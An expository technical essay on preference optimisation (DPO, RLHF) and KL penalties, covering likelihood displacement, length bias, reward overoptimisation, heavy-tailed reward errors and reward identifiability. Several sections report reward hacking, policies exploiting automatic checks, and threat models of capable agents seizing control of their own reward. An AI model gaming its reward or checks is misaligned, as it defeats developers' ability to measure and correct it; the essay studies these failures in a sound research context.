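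| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Opposite or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. A similar pattern appeared with IPO and with models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

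Training a model to prefer one response over another can raise the probability of a third response more than either, because of how the network computes probabilities. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the network's internal state. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. As a simplified example, suppose "No" is preferred to "Never" and the vectors are single numbers measuring negativity, 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". The preferred number minus the rejected one is −1, so a training step lowers the state. If the state falls by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both.

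For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the network's internal states over the tokens of each response, which gives a vector h⁺ for the preferred response and h⁻ for the rejected one. The score is then

CHES = ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩ − ‖h⁺‖²

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. It is 0 if the two vectors are identical and negative if they point in opposite directions. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement in two public preference datasets, and measures based on shared words did not find them.

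Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

The formula still returns a reward for these models. For OLMo-1B, the log-ratio is about −4.4 nats for "No", lower for "Never", and positive for "Yes". The implied reward therefore ranks the labelled pair correctly but wrongly ranks "Yes" highest. The error comes partly from the data, which included no comparisons with "Yes", and partly from the estimate, because the network's geometry pushed the reward for "Yes" too high.

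Later work finds the same pattern. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the rejected response has the larger influence because of the shape of the logarithm. Suppose both responses have a probability of 0.02. Cutting the rejected one to 0.002 widens the log-probability gap by 2.3 nats and frees 0.018 of probability, which can go to text outside the data. Widening the gap by the same amount with the preferred response means raising it to 0.2, which takes 0.18 from everything else, ten times as much. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the outcome also depends heavily on the model that DPO starts from, so biases from the supervised stage can carry through.

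*ACPO* (2026) reports the same shape in a model that handles images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose early in training, then declined after about 1,000 steps to around +2, while the implicit reward of the rejected responses fell to −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, but it would not count under Razin and colleagues' definition. Implicit rewards start at zero, so at +2 the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference model. About 25 of the 27-point margin came from pushing the rejected responses down. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report falling probabilities for both responses, and looks for a replacement for the KL divergence that would prevent this, so researchers had not settled on a standard fix by early 2026.

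### Length

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response has more terms. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. In both datasets, the preferred answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for dialogue. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as the preferred or rejected ones, and a smaller β made them longer.

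Park and colleagues then found that implicit reward had little or no relation to length on responses from the preference data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on responses the DPO model itself had written. They interpret this as the implicit version of a known problem with explicit reward models, which give unreliable scores to text unlike their training data.

Arithmetic probably accounts for part of the contrast. At any point in a response, the average log-ratio of the next token is a KL divergence, and so never negative, if the policy chooses the token, but minus a KL divergence, and so never positive, if the reference model does. A policy that differs from the reference by about 0.1 nats at every token would build up roughly 10 nats over 100 tokens of its own writing and 20 nats over 200, regardless of the answer's quality. This is consistent with the formula, because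 a policy whose log-ratios keep adding up is optimal only for a reward that favours length. If the reward ignored length, the optimal policy's log-ratios would have to cancel out over a long answer. People's reward may not favour length nearly as much, so the error comes mainly from the estimate, with a small bias in the labels adding to it.

Park and colleagues' correction subtracts α for each token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Solving for the reward then gives

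r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) + α · (number of tokens in y)

and the DPO loss gains a term equal to α times the difference in length between the two responses. With α = 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the predicted margin. At the start of training the model then already predicts that preference with 73% probability, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Training therefore learns more from the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. Anyone reading a reward off the resulting model has to add α times the length back to the implicit reward.

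The corrected models' answers stayed close in length to the supervised model's. When GPT-4 judged answers to 256 prompts, corrected models with a small β had win rates up to 20 points higher on dialogue, and 15 points higher on summaries, than ordinary DPO models with a large β that wrote answers of the same length. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). With the correction, the win rate kept improving for two epochs and ended higher, with less than 40% of the KL divergence.

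This may also apply to Lin and colleagues' iterative training, where the implicit reward model ranked responses from DPO-trained models. If its scores depended partly on length, some of the new preference pairs would have taught the model to write longer responses, which does not raise the length-corrected AlpacaEval score. Lin and colleagues did not test this, so token-level cues and length remain competing explanations for the gap between 11.13 and 13.86.

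## If the reward is wrong, how much does the KL penalty protect?

Even a policy that reaches the exact optimum is only as good as the reward in the formula. Developers often justify the KL penalty as protection against the reward model's mistakes. Suppose that in the toy case C reads well but is false. The reward model still gives it 3, but its true value is 0, while the rewards of A and B are correct. The optimal policies for the measured reward then do as follows:

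| Policy | Measured reward | True reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 1.55 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 2.74 | 0.08 | 2.37 |
| Everything on C | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

Measured reward rises all the way down the table, while true reward rises a little and then falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

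The posterior formula shows why the true reward can rise and then fall as β decreases. The optimal policy's average true reward differs from the reference model's by the covariance, under the reference model, between true reward and exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the measured reward. When β is large, exp(r/β) is nearly linear in r, so average true reward rises if true and measured reward are positively correlated among ordinary responses. When β is small, the responses with the highest measured reward get most of the weight, so the average depends mainly on their true reward.

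*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies the same covariance to the measured reward and finds that the gain in measured reward equals β · [KL(π\*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π\*)]. In the toy case at β = 1 this is 0.68 + 0.47 = 1.15, as before. Because β changes along the curve, this identity is compatible with a square-root relation between reward and KL, and for normally distributed rewards it gives the square root exactly. The paper therefore goes too far in presenting the identity as disproving that relation.

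### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in GPT-3 models. Because human labels were too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for true preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

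Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with two curves, where a and b are constants:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve loses its whole gain by four times the KL of its peak, and the PPO curve by about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

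All these PPO runs had a KL coefficient of zero. Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient in a separate set. At a given KL, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. Their gold scores followed the same curve as before and stopped earlier on it, so the researchers compared the penalty to early stopping. The formula explains the higher proxy scores, because the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, but the extra reward was evidently error. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, so the runs without a penalty were still restrained.

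In DPO, the implicit reward takes the place of the proxy reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL from the reference model grew. The runs with the loosest constraint peaked after about a quarter of an epoch. IPO and larger models overoptimised less, and the decline remained after correcting for length. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had no clear relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have used it to find the peak.

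A more recent test supports Gao and colleagues' finding about the penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every setting when measured with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b.

How much divergence is safe should depend on how much data went into the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

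σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, and the best of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n). The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, and any divergence beyond that gains nothing. In this model, the true reward levels off if the proxy makes the best use of the data, and it falls only if the proxy overrates some responses.

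Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. When the labels were noisy, log M explained slightly more than √log M. The data show that the gain grows very slowly, but they do not settle the exact curve. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses rather than training policies.

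### Errors with heavy tails

Let X be the error of a response, its measured reward minus its true reward. A standard inequality, which Aouad and colleagues also use, limits how far a policy can raise the average error. For any t > 0,

E[X] under the policy ≤ ( KL(π, π_ref) + log E[exp(t · X)] ) / t

where the average on the right runs over the reference model's responses. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of t gives σ√(2 · KL). A KL of 2 nats then lets errors inflate the measured reward by at most two standard deviations.

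The limit fails if X has a heavy upper tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. E[exp(t · X)] is then infinite for every positive t. When the measured reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, so there is no optimal policy, because any policy can be improved on.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policy then reaches any average measured reward one likes with a KL as close to zero as one likes. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for a constant c. Suppose the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so its average reward is 1.5, and let c = 10:

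| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference | Chance of exceeding it, policy | Gain in measured reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are ordinary ones from the reference model. Measured reward has risen from 1.5 to 16.5, but if the extreme scores are errors, true reward hardly changes. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same construction needs a KL divergence of about 10 nats to raise measured reward by 10.

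Thin tails help most when the error X is also independent of the true reward V. The weight exp((V + X)/β) is then the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so at a given β the true rewards are distributed exactly as they would be with an error-free reward. If V has no upper bound, lowering β raises the true reward without limit. The proof of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* assumes its conclusion, but the factorisation proves it for tails thinner than exponential. The error still adds to the KL divergence. If V and X are normal with equal variance, half of the KL comes from raising X, and the true gain is 71% of what an accurate reward would give at the same KL.

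Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, so their errors cannot have been of this kind. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true reward depend on each other, and they give an example of the harm this can do. True reward is standard normal. The reward model is exact for responses whose true reward lies beyond −1 or 1, and for the rest it adds normal noise with mean zero and variance 4. The errors are thin-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores belong to ordinary responses with lucky errors, and under ever stricter selection the average true reward approaches 1 and goes no higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better responses within the ordinary range keep an advantage.)

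Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. On 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one scored only 1.9 above the average and had a log-probability of about −1,340, so producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

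That is good but limited evidence against heavy tails in those two models. A sample of 16,000 contains almost nothing rarer than one in 16,000, but a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can concentrate on rarer responses. The researchers also measured the reward, not its error, which they could not observe. A bounded reward rules out heavy tails, but it can misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has to care about very large losses.

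### Rare behaviour and the reference model

A common argument for the penalty is that whatever the reference model almost never does, the tuned policy will almost never do either. How far this holds depends on whether one fixes the KL or fixes β. Suppose the reference model behaves in some harmful way once in a billion responses. A KL budget alone allows a surprising amount of it:

| KL budget in nats | Largest possible share of harmful responses |
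|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 52% |

A bounded reward gives a stronger guarantee. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of any behaviour by at most exp(R/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a harmful behaviour that the reference model produces once in a billion responses appears at most about once in 45,000, however wrong its reward is. With β = 0.001, the factor is exp(1000), so the upper bound on the probability is far above 1 and guarantees nothing.

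*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defends the KL penalty using the Bayesian reading. If fine-tuning only updates a model's predictions of text, the result should still behave like a predictor. Conditioning on an event of probability q gives a KL divergence of exactly log(1/q) nats from the reference model, so a policy 10 nats away is like a prediction conditioned on something that happens once in 22,000 texts. Hubinger and colleagues concede that an explicit penalty adds little over early stopping. They also warn that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. For example, the most probable author of an extraordinarily capable text might be a malign AI.

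The KL penalty's protection also depends on the reference model having a good mix of behaviours. If an automatic check accepts both correct answers and exploits, and rewards them equally, the optimal policy keeps the two in the reference model's proportions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where this did harm. Training without a penalty reduced the share of exploits, but raising β to 0.3 undid the improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under other conditions in the same experiments, the trained policy produced only exploits, and keeping the reference model's proportions would have been far better.

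### When the reference model is an imitator

The reference model only approximates the people whose text it learned from, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that this undermines the penalty. Training the reference model keeps KL(people, reference) small, which ensures that it covers what the people do but not that it excludes what they never do. If it takes some action 1% of the time that they never take, and otherwise matches them, this KL is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference model would then incur no KL penalty, even though KL(policy, people) would be infinite.

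Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives each a prior of 2^(−length), where length is the program's length in bits. If a program predicts the demonstrators well, a copy with an added instruction to start maximising the reward after some event E fits the data equally well until E happens. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the copy keeps at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy can then wait for E and follow the copy, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 14 nats over its lifetime.

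More demonstrations do not solve this problem, because they cover only situations that have already occurred. As demonstrations accumulate, the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They infer that the safe KL budget grows just as slowly. This is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent can get it only by taking control of its own reward, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy.

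The researchers tried a weaker version with a real model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B served as both the student and the reference model. The reward was how positive a classifier rated each student reply. Because a fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over the 256-token episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after some silence Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

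GPT-3.5, comparing transcripts, judged the 20-nat agent better than the untuned model only 11% of the time, and the 10-nat agent 15% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common, so total KL is a better guide to the change in behaviour than KL per token. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 would look like this, but they did not count. Language models are known to continue any repetition they have started, which could explain the result without a Bayesian imitator's open-mindedness. Still, the experiment shows that 10 or 20 nats, an ordinary amount in RLHF, can be enough to replace a conversation with a degenerate pattern.

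Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no policy with finite KL can take it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remainder. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, a policy's KL from the imitator is at least its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting KL from the imitator also limits KL from the demonstrator. The calculation is intractable and nobody has tested it on a language model. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that such an agent might be much less capable.

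### Replacing the KL penalty

Some measures of distance protect less than KL. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is the same whether 1% of probability moves onto a common response or onto one the reference would never give. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even when the reference imitates the trusted people perfectly.

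A chi-squared penalty protects more than a KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/π_ref under the policy, minus 1, so it grows with the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a threshold of 10,000 has a KL of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of a million. As long as the reward error has finite variance under the reference model, it can raise the average measured reward by at most its standard deviation under that model times the square root of the divergence.

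Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan build a guarantee on this in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They assume that measured and true reward have a correlation ρ under the reference policy. The true reward then improves whenever the gain in measured reward, in standard deviations, exceeds √(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With ρ = 0.8, a policy with a divergence of 1 that raises the measured reward by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. For agents that act over many steps, they penalise changes in the states an agent visits, not only in the actions it chooses. This gave higher true reward than penalising changes in actions alone in all their test environments, and chi-squared often did better than KL.

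The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of ρ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the framework, in which the right penalty strength is the standard deviation of the measured reward times √(1 − ρ²). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to preference learning and bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of a good policy. The bound depends on how well the reference model covers the good policy's responses.

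A chi-squared penalty also changes the formula for recovering the reward. With coefficient γ, the optimal ratio π/π_ref is linear in the reward, cut off at zero. Above the cutoff, the reward gap between two responses is 2γ times the gap between their ratios. In the toy case with γ = 1, the ratios for A, B and C are 0.8, 1.3 and 2.3, so the reward gaps are 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C. Applying β times the log-ratio to such a model would give the wrong rewards.

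A stronger penalty that stops a policy from exploiting rare errors in the reward also stops it from adopting rare good answers. A model that learns to reliably solve a problem it used to solve once in a million attempts has a KL divergence of about 14 nats from its reference, but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

Other methods correct the reward without changing the distance penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of responses that look atypical, so that best-of-n sampling avoids answers the reward model cannot score reliably. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that combining several reward models reduces the damage from reward errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read the policy's responses during training and write penalties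 for flaws that the reward model seems to favour. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding these penalties allowed longer training and better results.

### What each side has to assume

The proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and by Cohen and colleagues show that bad policies with a small KL exist, but such a policy does harm only if training finds it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is extremely unlikely to sample a response with probability 10⁻¹⁸. An agent that can work out which response would score highest does not have to find it by chance, so both arguments matter most for systems more capable than those in the experiments. Similarly, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed and flawed objective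 is safe when behaviour is simple or random but catastrophic when the agent is sufficiently capable. They also prove that limiting capability to the right degree avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

The decline that Gao and colleagues measured can occur without heavy tails or unprecedented events. In the toy case, one overrated response among three was enough, even though every reward was bounded. The protection from the penalty therefore depends on the size of R/β and on how rare overrated responses are under the reference model. With typical settings, such as rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by 3 gains a factor of e³⁰, about ten trillion. At the optimum, that would make a one-in-a-billion mistake the main output. Tuned models stay closer to their references than this mostly because training stops long before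 the optimum, or because a controller holds the KL at a target. Choosing that stopping point well requires some check on quality other than the reward.

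## Does the ratio say what the model is trying to achieve?

The formula gives an implicit reward for any model, however it came about, so the reward does not by itself show what the tuned model is trying to achieve. Reading it as the model's goal resembles the way we often explain people, by asking what they would have to want for their choices to make sense.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

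Take any policy π that can produce the same responses as the reference model, and hold it fixed. Define the reward as s(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The score of any other policy q under the KL-regularized objective is then

J(q) = Σ q · [ β log(π/π_ref) − β log(q/π_ref) ] = −β · Σ q · log(q/π) = −β · KL(q, π)

The reference model cancels. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so π is the unique best policy for this reward. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*.

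The argument doesn't depend on how π arose. Suppose a bug corrupts the toy model so that it gives A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. With β = 1, the formula returns rewards of 0.25, −1.02 and −1.61, and the corrupted model is exactly optimal for them. Rafailov and colleagues also noted in 2024 that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward, but that this reward may be erratic.

Yamashita and colleagues caution that the identity does not imply that training maximised any single reward. The identity holds for one fixed set of weights, and each training step changes the weights and therefore the implicit reward. A model can thus be optimal for a different reward at every step.

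### Predictions that could fail

In the toy case, a reward has two independent gaps and a policy has two independent probabilities, so some reward always fits a single policy exactly. A second policy adds two more independent probabilities, so the same reward may not fit both policies exactly.

Changing β gives one such test. The implicit rewards of the β = 1 policy predict that training at β = 2 will produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. Suppose a real run at β = 2 gave 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 instead. These probabilities imply that B and C are equally good and both 2.5 better than A, whereas the first policy implied that B was 1 better than A and C was 2 better than B. No single reward fits both runs, so if they were trained on the same reward, at least one did not reach its optimum.

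Another test is to change the reference model. If fine-tuning starts from a model with probabilities 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the same rewards predict fine-tuned probabilities of 0.03, 0.28 and 0.69.

Predicting the log-ratios on new prompts is a harder test, because the rewards for one prompt don't determine the rewards for the next. It requires a rule that covers many prompts, such as "toxic wording lowers the reward". If a short rule accounts for the log-ratios on a thousand prompts and then predicts them on another thousand, it describes something the model learned in training.

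Passing these tests would show that training responded consistently to the reward, but not that the network represents the reward or would look for new ways to obtain it.

### What the formula takes as given

Inferring a reward from a policy requires knowing the reference model and the value of β, and assuming that training reached the optimum. An error in each has a different effect on the inferred reward.

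Suppose the toy policy came from training at β = 1, but someone reads it with β = 0.1. Up to a constant, the rewards 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The order is right, and training a new policy at β = 0.1 on the misread rewards would reproduce the original, because only r/β matters. The mistake appears when the rewards meet anything with a scale of its own:

- Under the Bradley–Terry model, the misread rewards predict that people prefer C to A 57% of the time instead of 95%.
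- A new policy trained on them at β = 1 would produce C 6% of the time instead of 42%.
- If a developer adds a bonus of 1 to A for some other reason, A becomes the best response under the misread rewards, but C stays the best under the true ones.

When β is unknown, one can set it to 1 by convention and treat the log-ratio as the reward. This choice only sets the units of the reward and gives no information about how strongly the training reward favoured anything.

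Using the wrong reference model does more damage. It adds β log(π_ref/π_wrong) to each reward, where π_wrong is the model used by mistake. This error varies between responses, so rescaling the rewards can't remove it.

The assumption of optimality can fail completely. Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 that an accidental sign reversal had trained a model to produce sexually explicit text, which the reward model had learned to score very low. An auditor with only the two models would infer a high reward for such text. That inference would match what training reinforced but not the reward that the developers had built.

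### What behaviour can identify

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has shown that a policy optimised without a penalty or entropy term gives little information about its reward. A policy that always gives C is optimal if the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, but also if they are 0, −50 and 0.01, or any others that rank C highest. If all rewards are equal, every policy is optimal.

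An entropy term helps because the agent then takes every action sometimes, and the frequencies carry information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) analyse this case in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, λ the weight on entropy and γ the discount factor, which shrinks each later reward. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with v as its value function:

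f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state. Since v is arbitrary, one free number remains for each state. Counting gives the same answer, because a state with k actions has k rewards, but only k − 1 of its probabilities are independent, since all k add up to one.

The result also holds for a KL penalty if log(π/π_ref) replaces log π, because a known reference model only adds a known term to the reward. If a whole response is one action, there is one free number for each prompt, which is the constant that DPO cannot recover. If each token is an action, there is one for every prefix, and this is the ambiguity that reward shaping describes.

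Cao and colleagues also show how to remove the ambiguity. If two agents share the same reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together fix the reward up to a single constant. In the token-level toy case, a reward of 0 for "Yes", 1 for completing B and 3 for completing C gives the same policy as rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and the model begins with "Yes" 71% of the time at β = 1. If training halves the weight of rewards and penalties one token later, the model begins with "Yes" 50% of the time under the first set of rewards and 63% under the second. Comparing the policies before and after this change therefore separates the reward for "Yes" from the value of what can follow it.

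According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a second environment does not identify the reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same shaped reward. In ordinary text, a token always extends the prefix in the same way, so the environment can vary only if tools or other people reply. Cao and colleagues' other method assumes that the reward is the same at every time step and requires that the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps. Text does not meet the second condition, because a ten-token prefix can only occur after ten tokens.

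In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. They prove that a policy with an entropy term determines the reward only up to shaping and changes that leave the average over random outcomes the same. In the earlier example, an agent runs a search with a one-in-five chance of success. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 2, as does a reward of 2 for either outcome, or −10 for success and 5 for failure. All three therefore give the same policy. But if the search tool improves until it always succeeds, the average rewards for searching become 10, 2 and −10.

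Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. The proof assumes that rewards depend on outcomes, so the result applies to agents with tools but not to a model that writes a single answer.

This ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same setting, since every reward consistent with the policy does that equally well. Predicting behaviour in a changed setting requires the actual reward, which a single policy does not determine. Cao and colleagues compare this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of models fitted to past behaviour. Such a model can describe what people did under one economic policy and fail when that policy changes, because people's decisions depend on their circumstances.

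The theorems also assume perfect knowledge of the policy and a correct description of how it relates to the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to settings with infinitely many states and actions, where one also cannot infer the reward for events that the policy never produces. In practice, nearly every possible response is missing from a few thousand samples of a language model, so its reward cannot be inferred from the samples alone. Access to the model's probabilities helps, because one can then compute a response's log-ratio without having to sample it.

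### Predictor, maximiser or bookkeeping

Researchers describe a policy at the KL-regularized optimum in three ways. All of them use the same formula.

Korbak and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as an updated generative model. Besides the posterior argument, they find it odd to call the process reward maximisation. Once the KL penalty is included in the reward, the reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it changes whenever the policy does. In their view, a reinforcement learning policy uses probabilities as a convenient way to represent a decision rule, whereas the distribution is the whole purpose of a language model.

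*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats prompting and KL-regularized fine-tuning as two ways of conditioning a predictor, and concludes that one should ask what kind of author or situation the model is now predicting. This reading can explain behaviour that looks like planning. In the toy case, tuning raises the probability of "Yes" from 30% to 71%, although "Yes" earns no reward. A planner would do this because "Yes" leads to C. Conditioning has the same effect, because evidence about a later event changes what is probable earlier. For example, learning that someone will find treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it likely that the treasure is there today. Similarly, if we keep each reference response with probability proportional to exp(r/β), 71% of the responses we keep will begin with "Yes". Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best framework for models trained with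 RLHF.

The Bayesian description has the same weakness as the reward description. Any policy π with a bounded ratio π/π_ref is the posterior for some evidence, because a likelihood proportional to that ratio updates the reference model to π. The description is informative when the evidence has a meaning independent of the ratio, as when the likelihood is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is inoffensive.

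The second view is that the policy maximises the total score plus β times its entropy. Rafailov and colleagues write the objective this way in their 2024 paper. The main evidence for this view is that the training algorithm increases this quantity, and that the same code with a different reward would produce a different policy. This view also handles random outcomes better, since an agent that literally conditioned on success would act as if it could control them.

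However, a finished policy does not always produce the response with the highest total score. It gives A 29% of the time even though C scores higher. The objective is a property of the whole distribution, and its entropy term rewards spreading probability over several responses. The word "maximise" fits the training process better than the trained model, which only samples.

The third view treats the implicit reward as only a convenient way to record the difference between two models. The proof that every policy is optimal for some reward supports this view, and Yamashita and colleagues' training method is an example. They train a model to write programs that are checked by several tests. Suppose there are three tests, and program A passes the first two, program B passes only the third, and program C passes only the first. A is better than C because it passes every test C passes and one more.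 Neither A nor C can be ranked against B. The method uses β times the log-ratio as each program's score and raises the probability of every ranking that places A above C.

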